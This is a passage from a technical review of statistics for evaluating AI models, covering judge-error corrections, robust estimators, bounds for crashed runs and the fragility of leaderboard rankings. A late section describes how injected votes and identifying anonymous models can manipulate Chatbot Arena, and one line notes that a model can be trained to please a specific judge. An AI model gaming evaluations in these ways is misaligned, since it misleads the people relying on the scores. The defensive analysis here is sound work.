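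Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. All the corrected tests kept the risk of false certification near 5%. Tests based on PPI usually certified good models more often than the new test did, but neither did so nearly as often as a test with known error rates. Feng and colleagues argue that their test is still useful because it shows the evaluator how good the judge is.

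The paper describes the 5% limit as guaranteed in finite samples, but its theorem adds error terms that shrink only with the square roots of the numbers of failures and acceptable answers that humans graded. If failures are rare, 100 human-graded answers may contain only one or two, and the error terms are then so large that the guarantee means little. The paper acknowledges that the approximation can be poor in such cases.

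### Comparing two models with one judge

Reusing one calibration for every model saves work, but the judge may catch one model's mistakes more often than another's. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.8 for model A but only 0.6 for model B, whose wrong answers are more persuasive. The judge passes 69% of A's answers and 75% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both scores with A's error rates, A gets 70% and B gets 79%, so the correction widens B's false lead from 6 points to nearly 9.

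*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case on real data. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The two judges were far better at grading Qwen (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma (J of 0.09 and 0.18).

| Gemma's estimated lead in biology (true lead: +4.8 points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
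|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With a shared calibration, the correction made a wrong answer much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and one of its two intervals missed the true value. Doubling the number of human labels gave estimates of +14.2 and +13.3, and both intervals missed the true value. Fiedler takes this as a warning against trusting any estimate when the judge is this poor. Chance may also have contributed. PPI++ is close to unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the answers for human labeling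 are chosen at random, and with such a low J it relies mainly on those answers. An unrepresentative sample of them would push all four estimates in the same direction.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference is compatible with zero. This check would have revealed the problem in biology. It would have missed it in mathematics, where the two models were practically tied (+0.3 points) and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. The separately calibrated PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence for a shared calibration, especially when two models are close, although failing it is good evidence against one.

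Separate calibration requires a new set of human grades for each new model. A developer can train a model to produce answers that a particular judge rates highly, which would change the judge's error rates for that model.

### Labels that are not random or not right

PPI gives badly wrong estimates if people grade only the answers that look problematic. In the earlier example, the judge failed 20% of the double-graded answers, and people would have passed a tenth of those. If people had reviewed only the judge's failures, the average human-minus-judge difference would have been +10 points, and the estimate would have been 92% instead of 76%.

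Oversampling such answers is fine if the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection. The evaluator can divide each difference by that chance before averaging, so an answer with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 answers. Weighting can't correct the estimate if some kinds of answer had no chance of selection, as with the answers the judge passed here.

Wrong human labels are harder to detect because all these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Feng and colleagues caution that any bias in the human annotations carries over to the certificate. Suppose 74% of answers are right, and the human graders pass all of those plus a tenth of the wrong ones. They pass 76.6% in total, and PPI converges to that figure instead of 74%. A perfect judge would then appear to have a sensitivity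 of only 97%, because it fails the answers that people wrongly passed.

An evaluator can bound the true accuracy by first putting an upper limit on the human error rate, for instance by having experts recheck a random sample. If people misgrade at most 2% of all answers, the true accuracy is within 2 points of the pass rate under human grading. Widening the PPI interval by 2 points on each side, from 76 ± 4.4 to 76 ± 6.4, then restores its coverage.

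### Few human labels

When human grades are scarce, the judge's estimated error rates can be implausible, such as a sensitivity of 100% from a dozen answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood, but keeps the error rates within set limits. Without the limits, the method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

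On toxic comments and unsafe answers, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 5% in the typical error. Fitting separate error rates at different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

Shen and colleagues calculated the limits as 75% credible intervals from the same human labels, so the limits add no new information about the judge. Such an interval excludes the true rate about a quarter of the time. The method reduces variance by allowing some bias. An evaluator cannot determine from the comparison of squared errors how wide an error bar should be.

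If the evaluator takes fixed limits on the judge's error rates from another source and those limits are wrong, collecting more data will not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. Suppose 1% of answers are failures, and the judge flags 90% of the failures and 2% of the acceptable answers. It then flags 2.9% of all answers, about two thirds of them wrongly. An evaluator who knew that the judge catches 90% of failures, but knew only that its false-alarm rate was between 1% and 3%, could conclude only that the failure rate was between 0% and 2.1%.

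### Judges that share errors

If several judges made their mistakes independently, each one's accuracy could be estimated from the pattern of agreement between them, without human labels. Dawid and Skene introduced this approach for human raters in 1979. But language models share training data and methods, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Robust ways of combining judges can limit the influence of a few bad ones, but not of an error that most of them share.

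*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that agreement between judges proves little about whether answers are right unless the judges are assumed to err independently. Any set of verdicts could come from judges that respond the same way to right and wrong answers, so the true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Adding more judges or prompts does not change this, and neither does assuming that right answers get at least as many votes as wrong ones. Any procedure that always reports an interval and has 95% coverage under these assumptions must report the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

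Outside evidence about the judges is what narrows the range. If a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b, the true accuracy satisfies

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. For a judge that passes 70% of answers, with a = 0.85 and b = 0.75, the range is 60% to 82%. This is wider than the 64% to 79% calculated earlier because the judge may now be better than the minimum by any amount.

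A second judge can narrow the range even if its errors are related to the first judge's. Suppose the second judge passes 60% of the same answers, with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.9. Its range is 56% to 75%. The true accuracy must lie in both judges' ranges, so it is between 60% and 75%. An evaluator who recorded only how many judges passed each answer would have to average the two judges' pass rates and their minimum sensitivities and specificities, which gives a wider range of 58% to 79%. In an application to toxic text with three models as judges, keeping each model's verdicts separate roughly halved the width of the range.

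Unanimous verdicts can also help bound a model's accuracy if people have checked some of them. Suppose the judges unanimously pass 60% of the answers, and human checks show that at least 95% of those answers are right. The model's accuracy is then at least 0.95 × 60% = 57%, however closely related the judges' errors are. The evaluator should choose which patterns of agreement to check before looking at the main results, or allow for having searched through many of them.

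## Robust estimators and bounds for corrupted, missing or unrepresentative data

Given a limit on how often judges err, an evaluator can place a model's accuracy within a range. Similar limits help when data are bad for other reasons, such as a broken test script, a crashed run, or a benchmark whose tasks differ from what people use the model for. With some kinds of data, the evaluator can also use an estimator that a few bad values barely affect.

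### Two models of contamination

In 1964, Huber modelled bad data as a mixture:

(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution the evaluator wants to learn about, and ε is the share of data points that come from another distribution, Q, which can be anything. Whether a point comes from Q is decided by chance alone and does not depend on the value the point should have had.

In a stronger model, an adversary sees the whole sample and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it with arbitrary values. Evaluators rarely face a literal adversary, but ordinary faults can be just as selective. For example, a time limit cuts off only the longest runs.

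An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of bad data it can tolerate before its error can become arbitrarily large. For the mean this is zero, since a single extreme value can move it any distance. For the median it is just under one half, which is the maximum, because nobody could tell good data from bad if most of the data were bad.

### Costs, run times and graded scores

Suppose 99 runs of an AI agent cost between $1 and $3 each and average $2, and a logging error records the hundredth at $2,000. The mean is then about $22, but three common robust estimators stay near $2.

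The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so distant points affect it strongly. Huber's M-estimator squares only the distances below a cut-off and lets the penalty grow linearly beyond it, so a point beyond the cut-off affects the estimate no more than a point at the cut-off. If the clean data follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation and the cut-off is 1.345 standard deviations, 5% contamination shifts the estimate by at most about 0.09 standard deviations in large samples.

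The second estimator, median of means, splits the runs at random into k blocks of m runs, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If the data have standard deviation σ, each block average has at least a 75% chance of being within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the block averages do. With clean data, the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8). One bad run can distort its block's average, so if 25 of 500 runs are bad, k must exceed 50 to guarantee that fewer than half the blocks are affected.

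The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest values and averages the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove a guarantee under the stronger, adversarial model. For data with a finite standard deviation σ, it implies that with probability 1 − α the error is at most

C × σ × ( √ε + √( ln(4/α)/n ) )

if the evaluator sets k to εn plus ln(4/α), with each rounded to a whole number. For 500 runs, ε = 5% and α = 5%, that means dropping 30 values from each end. The second term shrinks as runs accumulate, but the first does not. No estimator can improve on either term by more than a constant factor. The theorem describes how the error behaves and is less useful for computing an error bar, because the constant C can be large and k depends on knowing ε.

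All three estimators can misestimate the mean of skewed data, and costs and run times are usually skewed. Suppose costs follow a log-normal distribution with a median of $2 and a mean of $3.30. Averaging the runs left after dropping the cheapest 10% and the most expensive 10% gives about $2.47, which is 25% below the mean even though none of the data are bad. The median is fine for reporting a typical cost, but budgeting for a million runs requires the mean, which includes the rare expensive runs.

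In the first example, the $2,000 run might have been real, perhaps because the agent got stuck in a loop. Horowitz and Manski (1992) argue in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* that an evaluator in this position should report a range. Under Huber's model, the clean mean lies between the average after removing the highest fraction ε of the values and the average after removing the lowest fraction ε. With ε = 1%, the range here is $2 to $22. A robust estimator gives the lower end because it treats extreme values as errors. Checking the log for that run would show whether the cost was real.

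### Pass/fail scores

Robust estimators reduce the influence of values far from the rest. On a pass/fail test, they can't detect a wrong 1 because it looks the same as a correct 1. If 400 of 500 results are passes, the median is 1, or 100%. Dropping 25 results from each end removes 25 fails and 25 passes, leaving 375 passes out of 450. This moves the estimate from 80% to 83.3% without any evidence that the dropped results were wrong.

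The plain average needs less protection here, because replacing a share ε of the results can change it by at most ε. What remains is uncertainty about which results are bad. If θ is the pass rate on sound items and q the pass rate on bad ones, the observed rate is

p = (1 − ε)θ + εq

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, θ must satisfy

(p − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ θ ≤ p/(1 − ε)

If a model scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark and 5% of the items are bad, its score on the good items is between 79% and 84%. It is 79% if the model passed all 25 bad items (375/475) and 84% if it failed all of them (400/475). The range is still valid if 5% is only an upper limit on the share of bad items.

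Horowitz and Manski call Huber's model contaminated sampling. They give a second range, p − ε to p + ε (here 75% to 85%), for corrupted sampling, in which errors may depend on the value a point should have had. If wrong answer keys are equally common among easy and hard questions, the rate on sound questions is also the rate the AI model would have with repaired keys, and Huber's narrower range applies to both. If the errors are concentrated in the hard questions, the narrower range still applies to the rate on sound questions, but only the wider range is safe for the repaired benchmark.

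Neither range includes sampling error. With 500 questions, extending the narrower range by 1.96 standard errors at each end gives about 75% to 88%.

When an outcome is rare, even a few faulty items can make the bounds on its rate wide relative to the rate. If a model fails 1% of safety tests and 1% of the tests could be faulty, every observed failure could come from a faulty test, so the lower bound on the failure rate is zero. Under corrupted sampling, the upper bound is 2%.

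### Panels of judges

Ratings from a panel of judges are better suited to robust methods, since a single strange rating stands out. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the usual average over judges with the geometric median. Each judge rates an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so its rating is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. A program finds it by starting from the average and repeatedly recomputing a weighted average, weighting each judge by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate.

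The method was tested with 13 openly available judges, mostly in panels of three, on three sets of rated answers. Between 10% and 50% of the individual ratings were replaced with four kinds of artificial error.

| Replacement rating | Fault it imitates | Geometric median compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on every attribute | A program cannot read the judge's output | Similar |
| Mirror image of the true rating | A judge that rates backwards | Similar |
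| Lowest or highest score at random on each attribute | A judge that confuses attributes | Error about 19% lower for one panel with 30% replaced |
| Random values far outside the scale | A program that misreads the output | Error 10 to 1,000 times lower |

With no replaced ratings, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, and typically about 1% higher.

The 19% gain is the most informative result because the much larger gains in the last row come from impossible ratings, which a range check would catch. In the most extreme case, the average's error was about 4,951 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the geometric median's error of 9.2 was also larger than the whole scale. The paper's proof that the average can have unlimited bias depends on ratings being arbitrarily large. On a scale from 0 to 4, corrupting 10% of the ratings can bias an attribute's average by at most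 0.4 points.

All the errors in these tests were artificial. The real errors that Acharya and colleagues measured were unreadable outputs. These averaged 0.6% of ratings on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but reached 33% for the smallest judge. An evaluator can recognise unreadable outputs and treat them as missing ratings, which is better than entering zeros and relying on the estimator to discount them.

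With three judges, the geometric median withstands one bad rating but not two. If each rating has an independent 30% chance of being bad, 22% of answers get at least two bad ratings. The theory also assumes that competent judges are right on average, so the geometric median, like the mean, keeps any error that all the judges share. In the data from Acharya and colleagues, the average correlation between two judges' scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 across datasets. They extend the guarantee to correlated judges but acknowledge that the extension is uninformative for a panel of three.

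*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how often language-model judges make errors together. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Dividing nine by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.39, gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong label. No method of combining the nine votes could recover the human label on those 29. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

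More varied panels help only somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

### Crashed runs

Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks. It passes 376 and fails 94, and 30 runs crash. Dropping the crashed runs, as is usual, gives 376/470 = 80.0%. Without any assumption about the crashed runs, the accuracy lies between 376/500 = 75.2%, if all would have failed, and 406/500 = 81.2%, if all would have passed. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) derives this kind of range for missing outcomes in general. Its width equals the missing share, here 6%.

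The evaluator should first check whether the results are really missing. If the agent crashed its own environment, a user would have got nothing, so for most purposes the run counts as a failure and the accuracy is 75.2%. If the evaluator's server went down, the run provides little evidence about the agent, and the range applies.

Dropping the crashed runs amounts to assuming that they would have had the same 80% pass rate. Manski points out that the data cannot refute such an assumption, because the results that would contradict it are missing. A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If the pass rate on the crashed tasks would have been between 40% and 80%, the overall accuracy is between 77.6% and 80.0%.

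### Doubly robust estimation

An evaluator who knows something about the crashed tasks can use it to estimate their results. Suppose 400 of the 500 tasks are short and 100 are long. The agent passed 341 of the short tasks. All 30 crashes were on long tasks, and the agent passed 35 of the other 70. If the crashed long tasks resemble the completed ones, the agent would have passed half of them, and its accuracy would be (376 + 15)/500 = 78.2%.

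With many task features instead of one, the evaluator needs statistical models. An outcome model μ(x) predicts the pass rate for a task with features x, and a response model π(x) predicts the chance that the run produces a result. The doubly robust estimate is the average over all 500 tasks of

μ(x) + R × (Y − μ(x))/π(x)

where Y is the result, and R is 1 for a completed run and 0 for a crashed one. The first term is a prediction for every task. The second uses the completed runs to correct the predictions, with more weight on kinds of task that often crash. Prediction-powered inference has a similar structure, with the judge's grades as predictions and human grades as the results.

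The estimate is right in large samples if either model is right.

| Outcome model | Response model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right: 85.25% on short tasks, 50% on long | Wrong: 94% for all tasks | 78.2% |
| Wrong: 80% on all tasks | Right: 100% for short tasks, 70% for long | 78.2% |
| Wrong: 80% on all tasks | Wrong: 94% for all tasks | 80.0% |

In the second row, the outcome model predicts 400 passes. The completed short tasks have 21 more passes than predicted and the completed long tasks have 21 fewer, so the corrected total is 400 + 21/1 − 21/0.7 = 391. When both models are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so halving both errors reduces the bias to roughly a quarter of its size.

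Both models in a doubly robust estimator assume that, among tasks with the same recorded features, crashes are unrelated to whether the agent would have passed. If the agent tends to crash on long tasks it is about to fail, the true accuracy could be as low as 75.2%, and the estimate of 78.2% would be wrong even with perfect models of the recorded features. Every kind of task must also have some chance of finishing, and the estimate becomes unstable if that chance is close to zero.

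*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) extends doubly robust estimation to clustered data, such as several ratings from one user. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 81,937 human-annotated messages from 9,808 conversation trees after hiding some of the annotations. Averages of the remaining annotations were biased, and their intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humor ratings, the interval that treated messages as independent still missed the true average, while the one that accounted for clustering contained it. They hid annotations according to features that the method could use, so its main assumption was true by design. For real missing data, they suggest calculating how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to influence both the missingness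 and the scores to change the conclusion.

### A different mix of tasks

A benchmark score can be wrong for the tasks that people bring to the model even if every result is correct and none is missing. An evaluator who doesn't know the mix of tasks in use can assume a limit on how much it differs from the benchmark's. Let Λ be a number such that no item's weight in use is more than Λ times its weight in the benchmark, which is 1/n for each of n items. In the worst case, the lowest-scoring items each get the maximum weight, Λ/n. The weights must sum to 1, so they cover n/Λ items, and the worst-case score is the average over the lowest-scoring 1/Λ of the benchmark.

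For a score of 80% with Λ = 2, the worst half of the items contains all the failures, which make up 20% of the benchmark and therefore 40% of that half. The worst-case accuracy is 60%. For pass/fail scores in general it is

1 − Λ(1 − p)

or zero if this is negative. With Λ = 1.5 the worst case is 70%, and with Λ = 5 it is zero. The formula is the lower contamination bound with ε = 1 − 1/Λ, because in both cases the evaluator removes the most favourable results and averages the rest.

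With a single run per item, this bound is often too pessimistic. Some failures happen by chance on items that the model usually passes, and a change in the mix of tasks cannot single those failures out. If the model had the same 80% chance of passing each item, no reweighting would change its expected score. If its chances were spread evenly between 60% and 100%, the worst half would average 70%. Averaging several runs per item before applying the bound makes it less pessimistic, but only partly corrects the problem.

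Sorting the tasks into categories can narrow the range further. In the crash example, the pass rate was 85.25% on short tasks and 50% on long ones, which made up a fifth of the benchmark. If long tasks are at most twice as common in use as in the benchmark, the worst case is 0.6 × 85.25 + 0.4 × 50 = 71%. The item-by-item bound for the same overall pass rate of 78.2% would be 56%. The 71% bound assumes that tasks of each length are about as hard in use as in the benchmark. No finite Λ covers kinds of tasks that the benchmark lacks.

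### Justifying ε and Λ

Horowitz and Manski argue that robust estimation always assumes a limit on ε, the fraction of bad data, whether or not the analyst states one. A breakdown point of 50% is reassuring only to someone who believes that less than half the data are bad. They quote a standard textbook that puts gross errors in routine data at 1% to 10%, but this general figure is weak evidence about a particular benchmark. In the RoPoLL data, the rate of unreadable ratings ranged from 0% to 33% depending on the judge and dataset.

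A random audit is better evidence. If experts recheck 59 randomly chosen items and find no faults, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the benchmark is faulty. The sample has to be random because reviewing only suspicious items, as Truong and colleagues did, finds more faults for the same effort but gives no upper bound on the total. An audit of answer keys doesn't reveal leakage.

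Usage records can support a value for Λ. If debugging tasks make up 10% of the benchmark and 25% of real requests, their weight in real use is 2.5 times their weight in the benchmark. Records cover only logged categories, so Λ for individual items could be larger.

An evaluator with no good basis for choosing ε or Λ can calculate how large it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a buyer requires 70% accuracy and the model scores 80%. Worst-case accuracy falls to 70% at Λ = 1.5. Contamination would have to reach a third of the items under Huber's model, but only 10% if errors can depend on the correct result. The buyer then only has to judge whether problems of that size are plausible. For rankings, a similar calculation finds the smallest share of votes whose removal would change the leader.

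### When the bounds are too wide

Critics object that such bounds are too wide to act on, and they are often right when the bounds cover several problems at once. For the agent with 30 crashed runs and a nominal score of 80%, counting the crashes as failures gives a lower limit of 75.2%. Also allowing for 5% bad items under Huber's model lowers the limit to 73.9%, and a Λ of 2 lowers it further to 48%. The upper limit is 100%. Few buyers would learn much from a range of 48% to 100%, and the score would be as low as 48% only if every problem were as harmful as possible at the same time.

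Manski argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A single number is more convenient than a range, but here it would depend on assumptions about crashes, faulty items and users that the evaluator has not checked. This is a good argument against reporting 80% alone. Manski also sees a large middle ground of partial assumptions, so the evaluator does not have to report only the widest range.

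Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. The range of 75.2% to 81.2% left by the crashed runs shows that the agent passed at least 75% of these 500 tasks, but it is too wide to rank the agent against another that scored 78% without crashes. Rerunning the 30 crashed tasks would take little compute and remove this uncertainty, whereas running 500 new tasks with the same 6% crash rate would leave the range just as wide.

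## Rankings that depend on a few votes

Suppose voters compare models A and B 100,000 times, and A wins 50,500 to 49,500. If the votes are independent, the difference in wins has a standard deviation of √100,000 ≈ 316, so A's lead of 1,000 is more than three standard errors. Yet removing 1,001 of A's wins, about 1% of the votes, puts B ahead. Huber's lower bound on A's win rate under 1% contamination also eliminates A's lead, since (0.505 − 0.01)/0.99 = 50%.

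Collecting more votes makes the lead more significant but not harder to reverse in this way.

| Result | Lead in standard errors | Wins to remove before B leads | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,050 to 4,950 | 1.0 | 101 | 1% |
| 50,500 to 49,500 | 3.2 | 1,001 | 1% |
| 505,000 to 495,000 | 10 | 10,001 | 1% |

### The influence of one vote

With only two models, it doesn't matter which of A's wins are removed to change the ranking. With 64 models, each vote affects every score, and there are too many possible sets of votes to try them all. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that testing every set of four points from a dataset of only 400 would take over 33 years at one second per test. They propose a shortcut called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP).

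The shortcut gives every vote a weight, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if the analyst removes it. A vote's influence is the rate at which a fitted quantity changes with that weight. For Bradley–Terry scores it is

influence on the scores = H⁻¹ × x × (y − p)

where H is the curvature of the log-likelihood, summed over all votes. The vector x has +1 for the first model in the match, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The result y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is its fitted chance of winning. Upsets therefore matter most. A loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning has a factor of −0.95, compared with −0.5 for a loss in an even match.

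The test of a ranking has four steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and choose two models, usually close neighbours.
2. Calculate each vote's influence on the gap between their scores.
3. Remove the votes that most favour the higher model, up to a chosen share α of the data.
4. Refit the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed.

In the two-model example, A's lead is ln(50,500/49,500) = 0.0200 in log-odds, or 3.5 Elo points. Each of A's wins has an influence of 1/50,500, so the linear approximation predicts that B takes the lead after 1,011 removals, slightly more than the true 1,001. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to genetics, notes that the approximation is most accurate for small sets.

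The sandwich standard error uses the same influences but combines them differently. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.0063 here, because random errors largely cancel. The 1,001 removed wins all push in one direction, so their influences simply add up, to 0.0198. Broderick and colleagues show that, in the linear approximation, removing a share α can reverse a result only if

lead / (standard error × √N) ≤ √( α(1 − α) )

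With 100,000 votes and α = 1%, only a lead of more than 31 standard errors is certain to pass. When all matches are close to even, as they are here, a lead of about 3.2 standard errors is enough.

A ranking can fail this test even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and no vote is unusual. In other data, a single point can change the sign of an estimate. Broderick and colleagues reanalysed a microcredit trial with about 16,500 Mexican households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4, and removing 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant positive effect.

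### Public leaderboards

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to historical data from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and related leaderboards for images, web development and search. It also tested MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written conversations.

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes | Removals that changed the top model | Share |
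|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Rankings outside AI can also depend on a few results. Removing 17 of 109,892 National Basketball Association games changed which team ranked first, perhaps because the league's best teams, like the best language models, are closely matched.

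In the human Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. The paper is inconsistent about which of them led originally. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1 compared the answers and rated the losing one clearly better both times. This doesn't justify deleting the two votes, because the search covered only votes that held back that version. Other models may have benefited or suffered from equally odd votes that nobody examined.

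Huang and colleagues found no systematic difference in fragility between rankings from human judges and those from language-model judges. In Chatbot Arena, the rankings from human judges were slightly more fragile at four of the five cut-offs tested, while on MT-bench the rankings from the language-model judge were more fragile at every cut-off.

They suggest that MT-bench is more stable because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Expert annotators can't fully explain this, because the version judged by a language model also needed more than 1% of votes removed to change the ranking. MT-bench also has only six models, compared with 64 in Chatbot Arena, so near-ties at the top are less likely.

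### Adding, reversing and removing

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the method from removing votes to adding votes, reversing votes, and removing a model with all its matches. They measure how these changes affect the top places, the order of the whole ranking and the confidence intervals.

The whole ranking is much more stable than first place. Reversing 30 well-chosen votes in the human Chatbot Arena data lowered Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the original order minus the share in the opposite order, from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Changing 30 votes at random had almost no effect.

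A stricter test requires the lower-ranked model to move far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlap. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as reversing the order alone. At the boundary between ranks 22 and 23 in Chatbot Arena, removing two votes reversed the order, and removing 19 met the stricter test.

Removing the most influential model from Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the positions of 28 others, one of them by ten places. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, the true gaps between the remaining models would not depend on whether the removed one took part. The changes must therefore come from sampling error, misspecification or both. Leaderboards routinely retire models, so rankings can change in this way without manipulation.

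### Missed cases

If the exact refit changes the order, the ranking is certainly fragile, but the search can miss a set of votes whose removal would change the order. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes two reasons for this. Votes with little individual influence can have a large joint effect, and one vote can mask another, whose influence appears only once the first is removed. Removing votes one at a time and recalculating the influences after each removal can reduce masking, but Huang and colleagues did not try this.

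The two leaderboard studies show how much the search matters.

| Dataset | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, people | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so changing a ranking usually takes fewer reversals than removals. In WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader by removing 179 votes, but Huang and colleagues needed to remove only 18, so the first search missed a much smaller set. All these counts are best read as upper limits on the smallest number of votes that would change the leader.

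The results for added votes need similar caution. Adding nine votes changed the leader in the human Chatbot Arena data, but Oyarhoseini and colleagues call Vision Arena, WebDev Arena and MT-bench "robust" because their search found no set of additions within 5% of the votes that changed the leader. In Vision Arena, 5% is nearly 1,500 votes. Far fewer should be enough, because adding a loss to a close rival lowers the leader's score about as much as removing a win. The search probably ran out of candidate votes, so the label is not evidence that these leaderboards could withstand manipulation.

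### Injected votes

Someone who wants to promote a model can add votes but usually cannot delete them. Huang et al. cite a 2025 study by Min et al. in which a few hundred manipulated votes among about 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Arena hides the models' names during voting, but other researchers showed that an attacker can often work out which model wrote an answer. They proposed requiring users to log in, limiting how often each can vote, and screening for suspicious voting patterns.

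Careless votes can also change rankings, though it takes many more of them. Zhao and co-authors, whose study Huang and colleagues also cite, found that replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that when a ranking is fragile, leaderboard operators could delay updates, report results more cautiously or collect more votes on the relevant models.

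### Near-ties and other voters

One can object that near-ties should flip when a few votes are removed, and that the votes lost in practice are not the ones that would change the ranking most. Huang and colleagues' results support this objection. They removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the top model never changed on any leaderboard except the human Chatbot Arena, where it changed 23 times. Randomly removing 1% of the data typically moves an estimate by a tenth of its standard error. A lead that is lost 23% of the time is therefore only about 0.07 standard errors, and an ordinary error bar would already have shown a tie.

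Close rivals also explain much of the fragility. After Huang and colleagues removed all matches involving the second-placed model, they had to drop 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. When they also removed the models in third to fifth place, they had to drop 63, which is still only 0.1% of the original votes.

Worst-case removal is meant to test whether a result would hold for other voters. Suppose that in the 50,500 to 49,500 example, a group that preferred B by 55% to 45% replaced a tenth of the voters. A's expected share would fall to 0.9 × 50.5 + 0.1 × 45 = 49.95%, and B would lead. A launch in a new country, a price change or the start of a school term could change the mix of voters that much. The standard error does not account for such a change because it describes repeated samples from the same population of voters.

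This reply works for leads that are statistically significant but small. In WebDev Arena, one model was alone in first place even when models with overlapping confidence intervals counted as tied, but removing 160 votes (1.5%) ended its sole lead. However, a worst-case analysis measures only how small a change could alter the ranking, and doesn't estimate the probability that the next group of voters will differ in that direction.

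### When to change the conclusion

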